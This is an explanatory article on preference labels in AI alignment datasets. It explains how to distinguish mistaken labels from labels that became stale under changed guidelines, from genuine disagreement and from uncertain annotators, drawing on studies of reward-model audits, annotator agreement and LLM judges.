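# Telling stale preference labels apart from mistaken ones in alignment data

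## How preference labels are made, and what a conflict with current judgment can mean

A preference label records that a person judged one response to a prompt better than another. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these labels to train language models, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question. The person who gives the label, who may be a paid contractor or a volunteer, is called the annotator, and the written instructions they apply are called the guideline.

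Preference labels often stay in use after the guideline behind them has changed. A developer who reopens an old dataset will find conflicts, where the recorded choice for a pair differs from current judgment, meaning the answer that today's reviewers give under today's guideline. Some of the old labels are mistaken, meaning they were wrong by the standard in force when the annotator gave them. Others are stale, meaning they were right by that standard but are wrong by today's. The annotator may also belong to a group that still disagrees with today's reviewers, or may have had no firm view and would often choose differently if asked again. The right remedy depends on which of these explains the conflict, and developers can seldom tell from the record alone.

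### From prompt to label

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and well-documented case of preference labeling. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, which partly checked how closely candidates' rankings matched the researchers' own. Most prompts came from customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of four yielded six pairs, and a ranking of nine yielded 36.

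The contractors worked from a detailed guideline, which changed during the project, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Later projects collect more information about each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset for which three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, and gave a reason in one or two sentences. The team kept the three annotations that agreed most. They discarded the pair if those three lay more than two steps apart, and otherwise averaged the three. The team thinks wide disagreement suggests that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed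 something important. The filter removes pairs of both kinds, so anyone who later wants to separate lasting disagreements from mistakes needs the annotations from before the filtering.

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on the subject, describes contracts under which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks to calibrate, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A label's date is therefore some evidence of its quality, even within one contract. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and both may be poor. AI models now supply some labels too, but the developers of the latest systems have not disclosed what proportion.

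Much of this history never reaches the person who trains on the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) says that a researcher typically has the prompt, the two responses and the label, often a timestamp, and only sometimes an annotator identifier. It does not list the guideline version among the usual fields.

### How a model learns from the labels

Most training methods turn comparisons into scores with a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward, a number that stands for how good it is. For a prompt x and responses a and b,

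P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the annotator prefers a. A difference of 1 in favour of a raises this to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%.

A reward model is a neural network that learns r from the labels. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

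−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from its original version. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model. They showed that the language model's own probabilities can serve as the reward:

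r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), plus a term that is the same for every response to x and so cancels out.

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen reference copy, and β sets how closely the model is kept to that copy. When this reward is used in the same loss, each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

With either method, the update is larger the more strongly the model disagrees with the label. Suppose a model favours one response by a reward difference of 2. A label that agrees with the model has a weight of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 in the update, while one that disagrees has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. An old label that conflicts with current judgment therefore produces the largest updates in a model that has already learned the current norm.

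The formula has no term for the date, the guideline or the annotator. If two people disagree, or one guideline replaces another, the model can only represent the difference as chance variation around a single fixed reward. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) let the reward depend on time as well. They note that changes in preference otherwise look like label noise.

Some labels that conflict with current judgment will average out in a large enough dataset, as the word "noise" suggests, but others will not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who write about annotators working under stress, explain that independent errors centred on a stable preference fade as labels accumulate, while a shift that pushes many labels in the same direction remains. A superseded guideline produces this kind of shift in the labels made under it.

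Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a reward model learns when labels depend on information missing from its inputs. They call this information "hidden context", and their examples include the date, the annotator and the criterion of comparison. In an Anthropic dataset, annotators compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a model trained on both parts together has no input showing which criterion applied. They prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average probability of beating the alternatives across all the hidden contexts. Labels from an abandoned guideline therefore count as votes alongside labels from its replacement, and the resulting ranking depends on how many of each the dataset contains.

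### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same item the same label, and intra-annotator agreement is how often one person gives the same item the same label on two occasions. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) link the first to the reliability of labels and the second to their stability over time. They searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics publications and found only 56 that report intra-annotator agreement. So for most datasets, nobody knows how often the annotators would have repeated their answers. Where researchers have checked, the rate is well below 100%.

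A raw percentage overstates agreement, since two people who choose at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, each containing a refusal and an answer. Both prefer the answer in 60 pairs and the refusal in 15. Only the first annotator prefers the answer in another 15, and only the second does in the remaining 10. They therefore agree on 75% of the pairs. The first chooses the answer 75 times and the second 70 times, so by chance they would agree on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60 of the pairs. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, which is much less impressive than 75%. For graded scales, weighted kappa penalises a wide gap between two ratings more than a narrow one.

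Ouyang and colleagues report that their training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement were one half, kappa would be about 0.45. This conversion is rough because the annotators could also declare ties.

Agreement figures give little information about why annotators disagree. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier Nvidia dataset whose annotators scored responses on several qualities, the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified how the guideline applied to edge cases and its vendor removed work by annotators who consistently agreed little with the rest. The clarification may have left some earlier labels out of date. The removed annotators may have been careless or may have seen the matter differently, and kappa does not distinguish carelessness from a difference in judgment. Wang and colleagues report a figure of 0.89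 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they calculated it after dropping outlying annotations and heavily disputed pairs.

Labels can be stale even when kappa is high. If every annotator correctly follows a rule that the developer later abandons, they will agree perfectly, but all their labels will become stale.

### One pair, four histories

In an invented example, a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. One response declines to answer and refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist. The other gives the maximum on the package, warns about liver disease, alcohol and other medicines with the same ingredient, and says when to seek help. A label from some years ago marks the refusal as better, but reviewers following today's guideline prefer the careful answer.

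The label may be mistaken because the annotator slipped. Perhaps the guideline at the time already favoured careful answers, but the annotator skimmed past the warnings or clicked on the wrong side.

The guideline may instead have told annotators to prefer a refusal whenever a user asked about doses. If the annotator followed it, the label was correct when it was made but is stale now. The InstructGPT project shows how easily the choice between two such responses can depend on the guideline. Its evaluation guideline let a much more helpful response win even if it was slightly less truthful or harmless, except in "high stakes" domains such as medical advice. Under that rule, an annotator who saw any dose figure as a risk could have ranked the refusal first. For the project's training labels, helpfulness was the top priority, and an annotator applying that priority would naturally have chosen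 the careful answer.

In another possible history, the guideline left room for judgment, and the annotator believed that a chatbot should not give doses to strangers whose health it cannot check. The annotator has since heard the opposing arguments and still believes this. This is persistent disagreement, meaning disagreement that remains after care, time and shared information. Some apparent cases are only different readings of a vague word. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both may answer consistently for years, yet a clearer guideline could still end the dispute.

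Finally, the annotator may have had no settled view. The form required a choice, so the label records an answer that could easily have been different a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They accept that annotators probably do have stable preferences where one response is clearly better, but they have doubts about value-laden judgments of harm or appropriateness, such as the painkiller question.

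We cannot tell these histories apart by collecting more labels of the same kind. If this pair had 100 labels, 70 for the careful answer and 30 for the refusal, any of the following could have produced that split.

| What happened | The 70 labels for the careful answer | The 30 labels for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Annotators applied the guideline correctly | Annotators misread or misclicked |
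| Changed rule | Annotators followed the new guideline | Annotators followed the old guideline |
| Lasting disagreement | Annotators who think adults should get the figure | Annotators who think a chatbot should not give it |
| No settled view | 40 from annotators with a firm view, 30 from annotators who in effect tossed a coin | 30 from annotators who in effect tossed a coin |

The Bradley-Terry model fits all four rows with the same reward difference, ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 in favour of the careful answer, so in each case it predicts a 70% chance that the next label will favour that answer.

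Current judgment can also be wrong. Today's reviewers follow a guideline, as the original annotators did, and they can misread a response too. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, about the same rate as Ouyang and colleagues' own contractors. The new guideline may also be poor, in which case careful reviewers will all make the same mistakes. If the careful answer about the painkiller contains a wrong figure that nobody checked, the old preference for the refusal was the better judgment.

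Even fairly accurate reviewers are wrong in a noticeable share of conflicts. Suppose that no norm has changed, that the old annotators erred on 10% of pairs, and that today's reviewers err on 5%, independently of the old annotators. Only the old label is wrong on 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs, and only the new label is wrong on 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. The labels therefore conflict on 14% of pairs, and the old label is correct in nearly a third of those conflicts.

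## Mistaken labels: what makes a label wrong, and how errors are found

A label is mistaken if a careful annotator, using the guideline and information available at the time, would not have given it. Rules the developer adopted later and facts discovered later do not make the label mistaken.

Some companies already audit labels in roughly this way. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, studied ratings of search results for music, video and mobile apps. They counted a rating as an error if an expert auditor judged that it violated the guideline. The auditors had helped develop the guideline, so they knew its intended meaning.

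The definition can be written more exactly. Let A(x; G, I) be the set of labels that a careful annotator could give to a pair x under guideline G with information I. A label y from time t is

- mistaken if y is not in A(x; G_t, I_t);
- stale if y is in A(x; G_t, I_t) but not in A(x; G_now, I_now).

A is a set because a vague guideline may permit both labels. Under this definition, a mistaken label can also agree with current judgment. In the painkiller example, an annotator under the old rule should have preferred the refusal. If they clicked on the careful answer by accident, they made a mistake, but today's reviewers would choose the same answer, so an audit that only examines conflicts with current judgment will miss it.

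### Hard cases

An annotator makes a mistake if they overlook the word "child" in a question about doses and so prefer the response with the adult dose, because a careful reader would have seen the word. A misclick is also a mistake, even though the annotator's judgment was sound, because the label records the opposite of what they thought.

It is harder to tell whether a label is mistaken when the guideline is vague. Suppose a developer asks annotators to prefer "the safer response", meaning the answer with the best warnings, but an annotator takes it to mean the refusal. The label is mistaken if the developer ruled out that reading in the guideline's examples or in replies to questions. Otherwise, the annotator followed the guideline, and the fault lies with whoever wrote it.

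Many studies would still count such a label as an error, because they compare labels with a reference answer. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), which also does this, reports that when annotators found the categories or the boundaries between them unclear, they made more errors of the corresponding kind. GPT-5 made fewer errors due to the model itself than GPT-3.5 did, but it was not much better at avoiding errors caused by ambiguity in the task.

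A label based on a false belief is mistaken only if a careful check at the time would have exposed the error. Suppose medical authorities recommended a treatment in 2022 and a trial in 2025 found it harmful. An annotator who in 2022 preferred the response recommending it was not mistaken, because a careful check would have confirmed the advice, but the label is now stale. A stricter definition would count the label as mistaken from the start, because the advice was always false and the label therefore broke any guideline that asked for true answers. That definition is coherent, but it makes annotators responsible for facts that nobody had, and the resulting error rate would be a poor guide to the quality of their work.

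A label can still be mistaken when many people share the belief behind it. If the guideline asked annotators to check facts, anyone who preferred a response claiming that people use only 10% of their brains made a mistake that a quick search would have prevented.

### Asking annotators about their own labels

One way to find mistaken labels is to go back to the people who gave them. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues did this in *VARIERR NLI* (2024) for natural language inference, a task in which annotators read a short text and decide whether a statement is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). More than one label is often defensible, so the team wanted to separate errors from human label variation, where annotators differ for valid reasons.

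Four annotators, made up of master's students in computational linguistics and one of the paper's lead authors, labelled the same 500 items. They could give an item several labels but had to explain each in one sentence, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations for every item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

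In one item, the text says a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." They had evidently misread cents as dollars. In the second round, all four annotators rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

Agreement rose as the team removed rejected labels. They measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle four annotators and several labels per item. Alpha was 0.35 at first. The team expected a low figure because they had drawn the items from a collection of disputed cases. Alpha reached 0.50 when they dropped labels that the original annotator rejected, and 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of the last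 increase is automatic, because removing labels that annotators disagree with raises their agreement about the rest.

Annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. The paper reports that annotators found errors in their own work on 37.6% of the items. This share seems to count every item with at least one rejected explanation. By the paper's stricter definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels are errors, and these can affect at most 26% of the items.

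The newspaper item also shows that the method may count a change of mind as an error. A second annotator had chosen contradiction because the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents. They later rejected this explanation, which makes the label an error under the definition, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. The annotator may have slipped the first time and then noticed, or may have meant the label and then been persuaded by a colleague's argument that the text gives only a lower limit for the price. The second round can't distinguish these cases because annotators were not asked why they rejected an explanation, and they saw everyone else's reasons at the same time.

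Weber-Genzel and colleagues did not issue a new guideline between the rounds, so most of the rejections are probably corrections. That assumption is much weaker for preference labels that are several years old, because annotators who reject their old choice of a refusal may be applying a rule that did not exist when they first labeled the pair. The method can also miss errors, since an annotator who misunderstands the task the same way both times will confirm their own mistake.

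A later experiment suggests that some of the rejected labels were not plain mistakes. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) trained small models on the dataset to predict how 100 crowdworkers would divide over similar items. Removing the labels that annotators had rejected made the predictions worse. For one model, the distance between the predicted and actual proportions (the KL divergence) rose from 0.170 to 0.251. Some of the removed labels may have been answers that a fair number of people would give. But crowdworkers make mistakes too, so the result is only suggestive.

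Both teams also tested whether software could find the rejected labels. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least likely to be wrong. A perfect ranking has an average precision of 100, and a random one scores about 15.

| Ranking method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| How readily a small model learns each label | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, judging explanations written by language models | 26.8 |
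| GPT-4, judging the annotators' explanations | 31.3 |
| Label choices of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 |
| Judgments of the other three annotators | 46.5 |

Three trained colleagues did better than 100 crowdworkers and better than any single model. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do as well as the colleagues. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict which labels people will take back, whatever their reasons.

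### Auditing preference data with reward models

Most preference datasets contain no explanations for the labels, so auditors look for labels that other judges dispute. They have done this most often with Anthropic-HH (also called HH-RLHF), which Anthropic released in 2022 with about 160,000 training pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' labels only about 63% of the time.

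A reward model's overall accuracy reveals little about mistaken labels in its training data, so an audit has to examine individual labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the pairs lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic-HH data, shuffled differently each time. For each pair i they calculated the average margin by which the models favoured the recorded choice:

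μ_i = (1/10) Σ_m [ r_m(x_i, chosen) − r_m(x_i, rejected) ].

They call a label normal if this average is clearly positive, ambiguous if near zero, and incorrect if negative. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

Some labels are clearly wrong. In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the recorded choice is "That's a tough one" rather than a paragraph of sound advice. The average margin for this pair is −5.86. It is 0.003 for a pair in which both responses ask the user what kind of running they want to do, and 9.16 for a pair involving a refusal to give out a singer's home address.

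To check the ranking, the team had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the 500 labels with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins. On the validation set, reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest margins preferred the wrong response more than half the time.

Because the ten models were trained on the dataset itself, a low margin means that a label goes against the pattern of the other labels. This can happen because the annotator was careless, or because the label was correct under a rule that applied in a different period. If 80% of a dataset predates a guideline change, the models' vote may well mark the newest labels as incorrect.

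An audit can avoid this dependence by using reward models that other people trained. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows up a 2024 study in which Yeh and co-authors compared Anthropic-HH with a committee of such models. The committee gave little or no support to over 25% of the data. Models trained on data cleaned using the committee's verdicts significantly outperformed models trained on the original data.

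The team then read samples by hand and identified six sources of unreliability. The table gives an example of each, and its last two columns show how often each source occurred where the team's own annotators disagreed with one another and where they agreed that both responses were bad.

| Source | Example | Annotators disagreed | Both responses bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | The user wants more ideas for dates, and the chosen response only discusses board games | 2% | 0% |
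| Subjective question, missing context | Legoland or shopping as a suggestion for San Diego | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | A follow-up question or an immediate answer | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Two weak answers, one of which some people find acceptable | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful | Both give advice on robbing a neighbour | 0% | 39% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | Neither understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

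Only the first row is clearly a mistake by the annotator. When both responses were bad, annotators still had to pick one because the original form had no option for saying so. Different criteria and thresholds may reflect a vague guideline or a lasting difference in values. Disagreement between annotators is therefore a poor sign of error, and only 2% of such cases were traced to mislabelling. The team reports that a committee of reward models can help find human mistakes, because its predictions differ from the original labels in those cases.

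A later benchmark suggests that many of the labels a committee disputes are not simple mistakes. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including one in which a committee of six public reward models disputes labels by majority vote. If the disputed labels were simply the wrong way round, flipping them should help at least as much as removing them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a model trained on the original labels scored 6.3 with an independent reward model. Removing the disputed labels raised the score to 8.5, but flipping them lowered it to 3.2. On Anthropic-HH, flipping helped, though slightly less than removal.

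When Yeh and Li read 50 disputed pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings or requests missing necessary information. Some of the disputed labels were correct. Yeh and Li point out that no preference dataset comes with verified answers, so nobody can calculate what share of the errors a cleaning method finds or how many good labels it flags.

### How accurate language models now are

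Language models now do much of the work of finding mistaken labels. The results depend heavily on the kind of data and on who decides what counts as an error.

The highest figures come from benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items, many of them preference pairs. Their method adapts a formula from educational testing. The probability that model m gives the recorded answer to item i is

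P = c_i + (d_i − c_i) · σ(a_i(θ_m − b_i)),

where θ_m is the model's ability, b_i the item's difficulty and a_i how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c_i represents success by chance, and the ceiling d_i is the probability that an extremely able model would match the recorded answer.

For a sound item, the ceiling should be close to 1. When the answer key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d_i = 1 and once with d_i = 0, and flag it if d_i = 0 fits the answers better. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% were mislabelled. Among all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 decided which items were mislabelled after seeing the judgments of several strong models, so the 95% measures how well one model-based method predicts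 the results of another.

The figures are lower for ordinary preference data. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for labels that contradict those of similar prompts. For each pair in Anthropic-HH, they found the 15 closest prompts and measured the probability a language model gave to the recorded choice, first alone and then with each neighbour as an example. They flagged pairs with a large drop in probability, which suggests that the label conflicts with its neighbours. They also flagged pairs with an unusually large rise, because the model had given most of these labels a low probability to begin with. Together, these pairs made up 5.3% of the training data.

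Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It disagreed with 32.4% of the flagged labels and 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. Flagging therefore doubles the rate of disputed labels, but Gemini still agreed with about two-thirds of the labels flagged. The 14.9% is also well below the roughly 25% of labels disputed in the reward-model audits of the same dataset. These figures measure disagreement with a particular judge and would differ with another.

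Current models often disagree about which labels are wrong. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, in addition to Gemini, judge the flagged pairs in the dataset's test portion. Any two of the three models agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on only 48%. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, at least two models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

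Song and colleagues also tracked how a model learned the disputed labels during training. By the end, the model ranked the recorded choice higher in only 41% of the confirmed cases, compared with 71% of a clean sample. This is good evidence that the labels conflict with the rest of the dataset, but weaker evidence that they are mistaken, because a minority of labels from an abandoned guideline would be just as hard to fit.

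Agreement with human labels can also make a judge look better than it is. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a simple model given only the surface form of responses could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. They also tested judges on edited responses. Judges scored 0.945 out of 1 for keeping their verdict when an edit changed nothing relevant, but only 0.319 for changing it when a small edit mattered. Such a judge could easily miss a wrong figure in an otherwise good answer about painkillers.

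### Why a recent judge flags stale labels

A language model learns what a good response is from recent guidelines and human feedback. When a developer uses it to compare two responses, it applies those norms unless the instructions say otherwise. Any label that followed an older rule then looks like an error.

Suppose annotators labeled 10,000 pairs with a 10% error rate throughout, and the developer has since reversed the rule that covers 1,000 of those pairs. A judge that applies today's guideline perfectly will flag the 900 mistakes among the other 9,000 labels. Among the 1,000 affected pairs, it will flag the 900 labels that were right at the time and miss the 100 that were wrong, because the wrong answer under the old rule is the right one now. The judge flags 1,800 labels, half of them stale, and the developer concludes that annotators erred on 18% of the pairs. A more capable judge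 would not help, since this one already applies the guideline perfectly.

The audits of Anthropic-HH may contain cases of this kind. Song and colleagues list "unhelpful evasions" among the flawed choices their arbitrator confirmed. Some of these choices were surely careless. But if an annotator in 2022 preferred an evasive response because their instructions put harmlessness first, the label was correct when they gave it. Song and colleagues did not compare the disputed labels with the annotators' instructions.

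Using several judges removes the quirks of individual models but not the norms they share. Song and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models may partly reflect common assumptions. Land and Bikel's method has a related problem because the models it uses date from 2023 to 2026, and the stronger ones are mostly newer. If developers changed a norm during those years, the newer models would increasingly reject the old answer, just as they would a wrong one. This hardly matters for mathematics problems but could matter a great deal for questions about when to refuse.

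The risk of confusing a stale label with a mistaken one is smallest when the flaw in the response does not depend on any norm. Song and colleagues found top-rated responses in HelpSteer2 that contained invented citations, gave wrong calendar dates or did not follow formatting instructions. It is hard to imagine a guideline that rewarded these flaws, so a recent judge can safely call such ratings mistaken.

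Telling the judge how old the material is may introduce a new bias. In tests described in *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers marked one response as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the dates. On a set of creative writing, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 16 percentage points towards the response with the recent date, and Gemini's by 4. The judges seldom mentioned the date when they explained their verdicts, according to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026). In these tests the dates applied to the responses rather than the guideline, so a judge might still be able to apply an old guideline faithfully if it had the text.

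Records of how an annotator worked offer evidence of mistakes that depends less on current norms. If someone gave a label in three seconds after a week of poor work, it is suspect under any guideline. Peters and colleagues trained a model on 42,611 audited tasks to predict errors from signs such as the annotator's recent error rate, experience and time spent on the task. Given one wrong and one correct rating, the model assigned the higher risk to the wrong one 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the product. That is only moderately accurate, but checking the riskiest ratings first made audits of music searches about 40% more efficient. The method requires work records and audits from when the annotators gave the labels, and public preference datasets seldom include either.

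## Persistent disagreement: when two labels are both defensible

Two people can read the same pair with care, apply the same guideline and still choose differently, without either label being mistaken.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in annotation, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and often they can. In one of her examples, someone who is asked whether everything is okay replies that they are just mad at their agent. One annotator may take this as a yes and another as a no, though both have understood the reply.

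Plank's term "human label variation" covers more than persistent disagreement. It also includes variation from uncertain annotators, who might well choose differently next week. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) gives two examples from MultiPref, a public preference dataset. In one pair, both responses list recipes for blue cocktails, but one adds a chatty introduction. In the other, a user asks whether an AI would need a body to be sentient, and one response says no while the other calls the question open. Annotators could disagree about either pair for years, but only the sentience pair gives them much reason to think the other person is wrong.

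### How instructions decide what counts as an error

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing annotators. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, and in descriptive annotation they give their own opinions. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how views on hate speech differ needs descriptive ones.

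The team randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guideline) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

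Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's does, but works for more than two annotators. The figures for the personal question imply chance agreement of about 67%, which is why 74% agreement gives such a low kappa. Annotators given the short definition disagreed about as much as those giving personal views, and on much the same posts, so they probably relied on their own opinions.

Suppose 19 of 20 annotators prefer the careful answer about painkillers and one prefers the refusal. If the developer told annotators to prefer a sourced dose with warnings, the outlying label is mistaken, and the developer should correct it or find out what confused the annotator. If the developer asked annotators which response they personally thought better, the same label accurately records a minority view, and deleting it makes the data worse. A descriptive label like this is mistaken only if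 it fails to report what the annotator thought, for instance because they misread a response. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes are hard to detect, because descriptive data has no reference answer to check against.

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction to alignment data. They class Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data as descriptive, because its creators mostly let crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". So when an audit of Anthropic-HH finds that a committee of reward models disagrees with a quarter of the labels, many of those labels may still be accurate reports of what one crowdworker found helpful. If a developer now adopts a firm rule, the labels that go against it become stale as training data but remain an accurate record of opinion.

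Some projects mix the two approaches. Kirk and colleagues point to an early paper on learning from human preferences that calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discusses averaging away the "noise" in the labels.

A stricter rule can make annotators agree more without making their labels better. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers defined their categories so tightly that annotators agreed closely, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll recommend detailed rules for things anyone can observe, such as the number of words in a document, but advise against defining a concept exhaustively when people must use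 their own beliefs to judge it.

### What divides annotators in preference data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They found that 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged, meaning that annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference.

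The researchers then read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the annotators could reasonably differ about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
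| What an unclear prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors or invented facts in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of them.

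That slightly overstates the evidence. The last row of the table covers errors in the responses, which some annotators missed and others may have noticed but thought minor, so it isn't a count of annotators' slips. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. If someone misclicked on a pair with one long and one short response, the difference in length would still look like the cause. Three of the researchers classified the same pairs independently and agreed moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. The study is good evidence that most contested pairs give people a sensible reason to differ, but weaker evidence that this reason produced the labels.

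Reward models do not show which pairs are contested. Zhang and colleagues trained standard Bradley-Terry models and found that using a small gap between two rewards to detect disagreement worked slightly worse than guessing. An AI judge picked a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged (74%) as in those where they agreed (73%). In contested pairs of an answer and a refusal, the judge chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. An auditor relying on this judge would therefore record many annotators who preferred a refusal as mistaken.

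*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) makes a broader comparison, between 13 language models and the people who classified texts in 14 earlier studies. Models and people agreed far less on texts that the people had also disagreed about. The study attributes much of the conflict to ambiguous texts or instructions. A model's objection to a label is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake if other annotators disagreed about the same item, but a dataset with one label per pair doesn't record that disagreement.

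Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out each annotator's reasons from their labels alone. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of a chatbot's responses in the same 350 conversations. For each person, they trained a small model made of readable rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". They compared these rules with those of a model trained on safety experts' labels.

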